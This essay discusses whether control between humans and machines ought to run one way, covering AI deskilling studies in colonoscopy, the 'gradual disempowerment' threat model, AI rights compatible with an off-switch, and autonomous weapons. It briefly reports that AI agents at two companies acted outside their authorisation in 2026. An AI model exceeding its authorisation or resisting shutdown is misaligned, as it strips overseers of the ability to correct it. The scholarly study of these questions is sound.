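Nicholas Carr uses aviation as a warning in his book *The Glass Cage*. *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, describes two crashes from 2009, one near Buffalo and one over the Atlantic. In both, the autopilot disconnected and a pilot pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward. The crashes killed all 277 people on board and one person on the ground.

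Carr connects such errors with years spent mostly monitoring instruments, which can weaken the ability to fly by hand. But we cannot tell from two crashes how often this happens, or whether the same pilots would have done better with less automation. The reviewers grant that automation has tended to make flying safer.

Medicine offers a more direct measurement. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for marking possible growths on the screen. Once the system was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was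 on or off. The 19 doctors had each carried out more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

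Taken at face value, these figures mean that the centres had come to depend, in Emerson's sense, on a tool that had not improved their results. After the AI was introduced, the detection rate was 2.9 points lower when it was switched off, but doctors using it found no more than they had once found alone. The difference between the original 28.4% and the 25.3% with AI could be due to chance, however. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors working without it have already become used to having it.

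The study cannot show that the AI caused the decline, because the patients before and after were different and other conditions also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and carried out nearly twice as many examinations. Doctors with more patients may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which may partly be a return to the average after a lucky period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

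Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to forget how to see an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, the doctors had acquired a habit of relying on the AI, which they could probably break faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell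 to 36.3% without it, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last periods were about the same. The AI helped these doctors while they used it but had little lasting effect on their skill.

The two studies are closer than they sound. The Norwegian result is uncertain enough to allow for a drop of around five points among the experienced doctors, and polyps of that size are easier to spot than small adenomas. The doctors in Norway also went without the AI for the whole last period, while those in Poland had it on some days and not others. A doctor who expects the AI back tomorrow may have less reason to return to her old way of looking.

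Losing practice in one task may also free a doctor for another. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in a letter about the Polish study. A doctor who relies partly on AI to spot growths might take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel, or to decide which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills they would need if the AI broke down or misled them. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, much like keeping the clerks who can schedule by hand. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers said they had meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

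A journal editorial on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results a reassuring signal. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the wider evidence on AI in diagnosis and concluded that it does not show how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI may be. That seems right, but dependence can grow without any loss of skill. A hospital that dismisses its clerks has lost its alternative to the machine even if they all remember how to do the job.

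### Institutions that no longer need people

Emerson gives an example of how someone can lose power without becoming more dependent. Two children, A and B, have only each other to play with, and they take turns choosing the game. Then a third child moves in nearby and makes friends with A but not with B. A now has someone else to play with, so B has less power over A, although B depends on A no more than before. Emerson would expect A to get his way more often over time.

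Jan Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could do to whole populations what the new neighbour does to B. They call this "gradual disempowerment", in a 2025 paper of that name. Chin and colleagues summarise it as a gradual loss of control of civilisation, in which economies, cultures and states drift away from what people want because of the incentives they face. The argument can be put like this:

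1. Firms, states and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI systems may come to do most of what these institutions need people for.
3. Institutions that replace people with cheaper AI will tend to outcompete those that don't.
4. The less an institution needs people, the less reason it has to serve them.
5. As one institution drifts, people find it harder to correct the others. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to voters who want those companies restrained.
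6. People could therefore lose most of their influence over what happens to them, without any AI having tried to take it.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to seize power, so there may be no moment when people know they should resist. Bales (2024), whom Chin and colleagues also discuss, distinguishes AI systems that actively exercise power over people from those that only undermine people's ability to get what they want. Systems of the second kind are enough for gradual disempowerment.

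A serious objection is that being needed has never reliably led to good treatment. Slave owners depended heavily on their slaves' labour and still treated them brutally. Many pensioners do no paid work, yet they receive an income, medical care and much attention from politicians. They have votes, savings and legal rights. If those can protect people whose labour nobody needs, the fourth step does not lead to the sixth.

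Someone who accepts the argument can reply that pensioners have working children and that today's workers expect to grow old, so a government that neglects pensioners also offends people it needs. Votes and property rights depend in turn on officials, judges and soldiers, who could refuse unlawful orders. If AI systems did those jobs too, a government would need the cooperation of far fewer people to ignore an election. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend much more on who runs the courts, police and army than on who has a job. A country could in principle automate its factories and still staff those institutions with people.

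The argument also assumes too readily that what happens to "people" happens to everyone. If a few companies own the AI systems that replace most workers, the companies' owners might have more power than anyone has had before. Most people would then have lost power to other people, as the clerks and the hospital did to the supplier. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that competition would constrain the owners too, since any owner who put human interests first would fall behind. Whether that is true depends on how much an owner would lose by stopping.

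### The pauses of 2026

Events at two leading AI companies in the summer and autumn of 2026 provide a small test. Both had found that AI agents had acted outside their authorisation. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

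In September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

The companies' managers decided to halt work worth a great deal of money, and the work stopped. This counts against any claim that people at these companies had already lost control over whether to continue.

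Pausing training is a fairly easy test, however, because a company can usually keep selling the models it has already released, just as a hospital can put off installing next year's version of its scheduling system. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use every day would be much harder. A few pauses in one year also cannot show a trend. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, later pauses should become rarer, shorter or narrower as more people rely on the systems.

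The companies' own statements suggest that competition already makes it hard for them to pause development. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic was giving up its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators, a step it could take alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed about the need to slow down and promised to match that commitment.

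Suppose a month's pause costs a company $50 million if its rivals pause too, and $500 million if they carry on and win over its customers. An agreement to pause together would then remove nine-tenths of the cost without changing anything about the models. Such an agreement would resemble Emerson's coalition, except that the companies would be joining forces against a situation they created themselves.

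Calls for coordination are weaker evidence than the pauses, because a company in the lead can gain from persuading its rivals to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that coordination was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

If competition does make stopping expensive, it is hard to say who has power over these companies. Neither the models nor the rivals demanded that training continue, and the rivals might have been glad to see it end. Like the hospital whose supplier has gone bankrupt, a company can find it very costly to stop and have no one to ask for better terms.

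## Whether control ought to run one way

The managers who paused AI training in 2026 used a power that many people think humans should always keep. The normative claim turns this into a general rule that control ought to run from humans to machines. Its defenders usually rely on one of three arguments, which give control to different parties.

### Three arguments for human control

Suppose a hospital's scheduling system drops a patient from its list, and he dies waiting for surgery. The argument from answerability goes like this:

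1. Someone ought to answer for his death.
2. A machine can't answer for anything, because it cannot face the family, compensate them or suffer punishment.
3. People can fairly answer only for what they control.
4. So people ought to control the machine.

The third premise is too strong. Employers often have to pay for harm caused by an employee, even when they could not have prevented it. Blame probably does require some control, but perhaps only over whether to use the machine. The philosopher Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to “Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence”* that even with "autonomous" weapons, some human is almost always plainly responsible for the decision to deploy them and for what follows.

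The second premise is also open to dispute. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a flexible bundle of obligations that a society can assign where it is useful. Giving some of these obligations to AI systems might let a court sanction a machine that has no owner. If the machine does have an owner, this could backfire by letting the owner shift blame onto the machine.

A second argument is that people subject to a decision should be able to contest it before someone who can change it. This favours the patient and his family. The hospital may have complete control over the system and still refuse to hear them. Bales makes a related point about whole societies in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, noting that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a loss of democratic human control.

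The third argument is that machines may need correcting. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere effectively with a machine, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Since we are seldom sure, someone should be able to stop or change the machine. This is a reason to give control to whoever can spot its errors, usually the maker or the deployer.

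The strength of this argument depends on how good the machine is. Suppose the scheduling system makes a bad decision in 2% of cases, and a supervisor catches 60% of the bad decisions but spoils 1% of the good ones. Her interventions reduce the error rate slightly, to about 1.8%. If the system's own error rate falls to 1%, they raise it to about 1.4%. She should then stop overriding single decisions, though someone still needs the power to withdraw the system if it gets worse. The error rate may also be unknown in advance. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects to treating reliability as a simple measure. A system that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with sicker patients.

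Direct control can even be dangerous. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, takes an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger tells a self-driving car on a highway to stop. A car that obeyed every order might brake at once and cause a major crash. The argument from correction therefore supports letting engineers decide in advance which of the passenger's orders the car will follow.

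| Argument | Who needs control | Is the deployer's control enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Whoever decides to use the machine | Yes, if a court or regulator can hold the deployer to account |
| Contestability | The people subject to its decisions, or someone independent acting for them | No, and the deployer may use its control to shut them out |
| Correction | Whoever can find errors and fix them | Usually, if the deployer has a reason to look for them |

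A company can satisfy its regulator, fix its software promptly and still refuse to listen to a driver whose account it has closed. That company follows the principle "Keep humans in control", but this does not help the driver. None of the three arguments implies that a machine should never constrain a person.

### Nyholm's new control problem

Control is valuable for what it leads to, such as answerability and correction. Nyholm asks whether it can also be good or bad in itself. Many philosophers think self-control is good in itself, as part of virtue, autonomy or dignity. Control over another adult is usually bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. Nyholm's "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over a machine is unambiguously good, given that it may resemble either self-control or control over another person.

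Controlling a machine resembles self-control when people act through the machine. If a woman uses an AI system to pursue her own goals, we can see the system as an extension of her agency. Losing control of it is then a bit like drinking too much and losing control of her car. Nyholm thinks organisations such as hospitals, police forces and military units can have this kind of self-control too.

In the police example, a force that closely checks its surveillance software may well be exercising organisational self-control, but for the people it watches, the software is a way for other people to control them. A machine can therefore resemble both kinds of control at once, and which resemblance matters more depends on whether one asks those who deploy it or those subject to it.

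Control over a machine most closely resembles control over a person when the machine looks and acts like a person. If a robot were a person, controlling it would be wrong, but not controlling it might be unsafe. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons and is more interested in robots that merely *represent* them, such as Erica, which Hiroshi Ishiguro built to look like a woman. Complete control over Erica would not wrong the robot, but it might symbolise one person's complete control over another, much as violence against a humanlike robot might glamorise violence against people.

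Nyholm finds it less troubling for Ishiguro to control a robot copy of himself, but most of us would be uncomfortable if someone made a robot copy of us and sold it to a stranger. Nyholm advises avoiding humanlike robots unless there is a strong reason for them, as there may be with Kaspar, a robot used in experimental therapy for autistic children. If people do build such robots, they could control them in a way that signals distaste for controlling real people.

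This worry seems real but limited. Hardly anyone objects to a puppeteer having complete control over a figure that represents a human being. So what the control expresses must matter, as well as what the robot looks like. An owner who enjoys ordering Erica about because she looks like a woman is doing something different from a technician who switches her off for the night.

### Parents, employers and guardians

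In a 2023 reply to Nyholm, the philosopher Daniela Vacek first points out that nobody should want *complete* control. A jealous man may want to decide whom his partner meets, but not how often she blinks. Complete control over an AI system would also defeat much of the purpose of having one. Vacek says the question should be about "considerable" control, which is extensive and fairly robust in its context.

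She then denies that considerable control over other people is wrong by default. Parents, teachers, employers and generals all have it and need it to do their jobs properly. Their roles also limit this control. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class but may not choose the pupil's friends. By the same reasoning, the owner of an emotional-support robot might properly make sure it is safe and helpful, but not make it hurt someone.

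Parental control is the easiest kind of one-way control to justify, and Nyholm accepts it. Parents control a small child for the child's own good, and should loosen that control as the child grows up.

Employers' control over competent adults can be justified because employees have agreed to the job, are paid for it and can leave. The justification weakens as these conditions do, so it is much weaker for a driver who cannot afford to log off than for a surgeon with three job offers.

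When a court appoints a guardian for a man with advanced dementia, he doesn't consent to her control and has no prospect of outgrowing it. Her control is still permissible because he can't make the decisions himself, she has to make them for his benefit, and the court can remove her.

If a robot were a person and its owner sent it out to clean offices, it couldn't resign, the owner would keep its earnings, and no court would oversee the arrangement. So the owner could not appeal to any of the three relations. Vacek's reply defeats the general claim that control over persons is wrong, but the owner of a robot person would still have a lot to justify. She leaves open whether control over advanced humanlike robots would be more like a reasonable employer's or a toxic partner's.

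### Arvan's trilemma

Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, uses Nyholm's phrase for a different problem. He considers three ways of building advanced AI that acts morally, and thinks each leads to trouble:

- *Inhuman agents* follow moral rules without understanding them as people do. An agent told to ignore anyone's preference for the suffering of others needs a definition of suffering. If its designers define it as signs of severe distress, the agent might free prisoners and stop parents from sending a misbehaving child to his room.
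- *Better-human agents* reason somewhat as we do, but without some of our faults. Correcting one fault can make another worse. An agent without any partiality might sacrifice millions of people for the greater good, and people disagree about how impartial a good person should be.
- *Human-like agents* have a moral psychology like ours, including selfishness and weakness of will, and possibly much greater abilities. They would plausibly be conscious persons with rights.

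Human-like agents raise what Arvan calls the new control problem, which is to ensure that they and humans exert a *just* amount of control over each other. He rejects the claim that control between humans and these machines ought to run one way, because one-way control by humans would be slavery and the reverse would be no better.

He is pessimistic about finding a solution. David Hume and John Rawls thought that justice is realistic only among beings with roughly similar powers, so that none can dominate the rest. Human-like agents might far surpass us. We could limit their intelligence or watch them constantly, but that may be an unjust way to treat persons. Enhancing humans to keep up could start an arms race.

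Rough equality may matter less than this suggests. A state is far more powerful than any of its citizens, yet some states treat most of them tolerably because courts, elections and a free press restrain officials. Arvan could reply that officials are humans with abilities like everyone else's, so other people can remove them. It is much less clear whether institutions could restrain a machine that outmatched all of them together.

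*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI system could in principle be a person without being able to feel anything. It uses Rawls's political conception of a person, which requires a sense of justice and a conception of the good. The paper does not claim that any present system qualifies. If its argument is right, though, proving that a machine is not conscious would not be enough to justify controlling it as we please.

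The partial answer comes from Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others have opposed rights for AI because they fear that such rights would make it harder to require an off-switch. Alexander and Simon argue that under US law the two are compatible:

1. The law already lets governments restrict the liberty of people with full rights to protect the public, through quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial.
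2. It judges these restrictions partly by whether they are temporary and follow a fair procedure.
3. Suspending an AI system while storing its weights and state is reversible, so it is more like detention than execution.
4. So the law could require an off-switch even in AI systems with a right to go on existing, subject to regular review.

Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Alexander and Simon neither recommend nor oppose building such systems, and call their proposal a plan B in case someone builds them. They add that a system with rights may be more willing to cooperate with being switched off than one that people can delete at will.

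The comparison with quarantine is weaker in one respect. A woman in quarantine can telephone a lawyer, but a suspended system can do nothing for itself and stays suspended unless somebody restarts it. A fair procedure would need someone to argue on its behalf and a date by which a court had to decide. Humans would still hold the switch, so control over whether the system runs would go one way, although they would have to justify their decisions.

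### A car that will not start

An alcohol interlock raises the question of what machines may do to people. It connects a breath tester to a car's ignition, and the car won't start if the driver's breath contains more alcohol than a set limit. The case for it is strong, because a drunk driver endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and alcohol impairs the judgement she needs to decide whether she is fit to drive.

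A driver who fits an interlock to her own car is like the man in Pettit's example who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard. The device blocks what she wants tonight for the sake of what she wanted this morning, so it seems closer to self-control than to control by somebody else. Firms sell other devices as aids to self-control. Nyholm (2025), in *Ethics of Behaviour Change Technologies*, describes a smartwatch advertisement that in effect promises viewers they will gain control over themselves. For the interlock to work, the driver must be able to withdraw her consent, but not instantly, and a day's notice would be enough.

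Consent does less to justify control when a court offers a convicted drunk driver the choice between an ignition interlock and losing her licence, because she may agree only to avoid the worse option. But if the court could fairly have banned her from driving, the interlock leaves her freer than she would otherwise be. Her conviction and the danger to others are then the main justification for the interlock.

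A law that put an interlock in every car could not rely on either consent or a conviction. It would also affect more people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose the device blocks 99% of drunk starts and mistakenly blocks 0.5% of sober ones. For every 100,000 attempts to start a car, the results might be:

| Drivers | Drunk starts | Drunk starts blocked | Sober starts blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
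|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted, drunk at 1 start in 20 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 475 | 9% |
| Everyone, drunk at 1 start in 500 | 200 | 198 | 499 | 72% |

The device is equally accurate in both rows, but in the second, most of the drivers it stops are sober. That might be acceptable if a mistake means a two-minute delay and a second test. A mistake would be much worse for a woman whose mouthwash sets off the sensor while she is trying to escape a violent partner.

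She needs an appeal that works in seconds, not a hearing next month. The car could have an emergency button that starts the engine, records that she pressed it and requires her to explain why later. Some drunk drivers would press it too, so falsely claiming an emergency would have to carry a penalty.

An appeal can correct a mistake about one driver but leaves the limit in place. If the limit is so low that it stops people who are safe to drive, someone must be able to change or repeal it. In a democracy, voters can press their representatives to do this, which makes the interlock much less like domination. But this protects convicted drivers less than drivers in general, because convicted drivers are a small and unpopular group. And if the manufacturer can change the limit with a software update, the legislature needs power over the manufacturer as well.

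With these protections, an interlock could meet all three arguments for human control. The legislature and manufacturer answer for it, the driver can contest a mistake, and engineers can fix the device. A machine would still be stopping a human from doing what she wants. The same questions about consent, appeal and repeal apply to an AI that can veto a drone operator's choices, although soldiers can rarely withdraw their consent.

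### Weapons without a live supervisor

Some military systems choose and attack targets after the people who launched them can no longer intervene. Many campaigners say that such weapons can't be under meaningful human control. Wood (2026) disagrees in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, arguing roughly as follows:

1. A person controls a weapon if its effects flow from her choices in ways that she can foresee and shape.
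2. Before launch, she can limit where, when and how long it operates, how far it can travel, what it carries and which signals count as a target.
3. If she understands the weapon well, these limits can make its behaviour follow her intentions closely.
4. So she can control it without supervising it during the attack.

His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, and might use it near farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. She could also require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks.

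A rule requiring direct human control over every attack would also prohibit some missile defences already in use. Wood thinks a supervisor who is present during an attack may even have less control than one who is absent. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from those onto which she offloads it. A commander who plans the anti-tank mission makes the important decisions herself, while an analyst who approves whatever targets a program recommends may have stopped deciding anything, even though she is present for every attack.

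He limits the argument to deployers who act in good faith and know their weapons, and he excludes systems that keep learning in the field. He also says the argument is not a positive case for using such weapons.

Schwarz and Renic (2025) may give the best answer to Wood in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, although they were arguing against another defender of autonomous weapons, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller. They ask whether programming a system whose exact actions nobody can know is the same as deciding in the moment to kill. A soldier who fires without knowing who is there still understands what killing a person means. They also doubt the evidence that machines can recognise targets reliably. One figure Heller cites, nearly 95%, comes from a company's promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

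Wood would reply that armies already use weapons like this. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and a soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot know exactly who is inside. But the comparison depends heavily on time. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters the target area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that one arrives is about 0.8% during a shell's one-minute flight, and 39% while a weapon searches the area for an hour. The commander's limits depend on what she knew at launch, and this knowledge goes out of date. A live supervisor could at least notice the new vehicle, if she had time to look.

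Wood accepts that precautions have to increase with distance in space and time. His argument therefore seems strongest for short missions in places where little changes, such as an attack on warships far from other shipping, and weakest in a city. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), which defends such weapons against their critics, similarly limits their permissible use to situations where they can comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers. It says this may be decades away in close urban fighting, or may never happen.

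The objection about the decision to kill does not depend on accuracy, so it would apply even to a weapon that met this standard. Someone who finds it convincing should also have doubts about long-range missiles and anti-tank mines, whose users may never know whom they have killed. Some people do, but their objection is then to killing at a distance, and putting a supervisor in front of a screen would only partly answer it.
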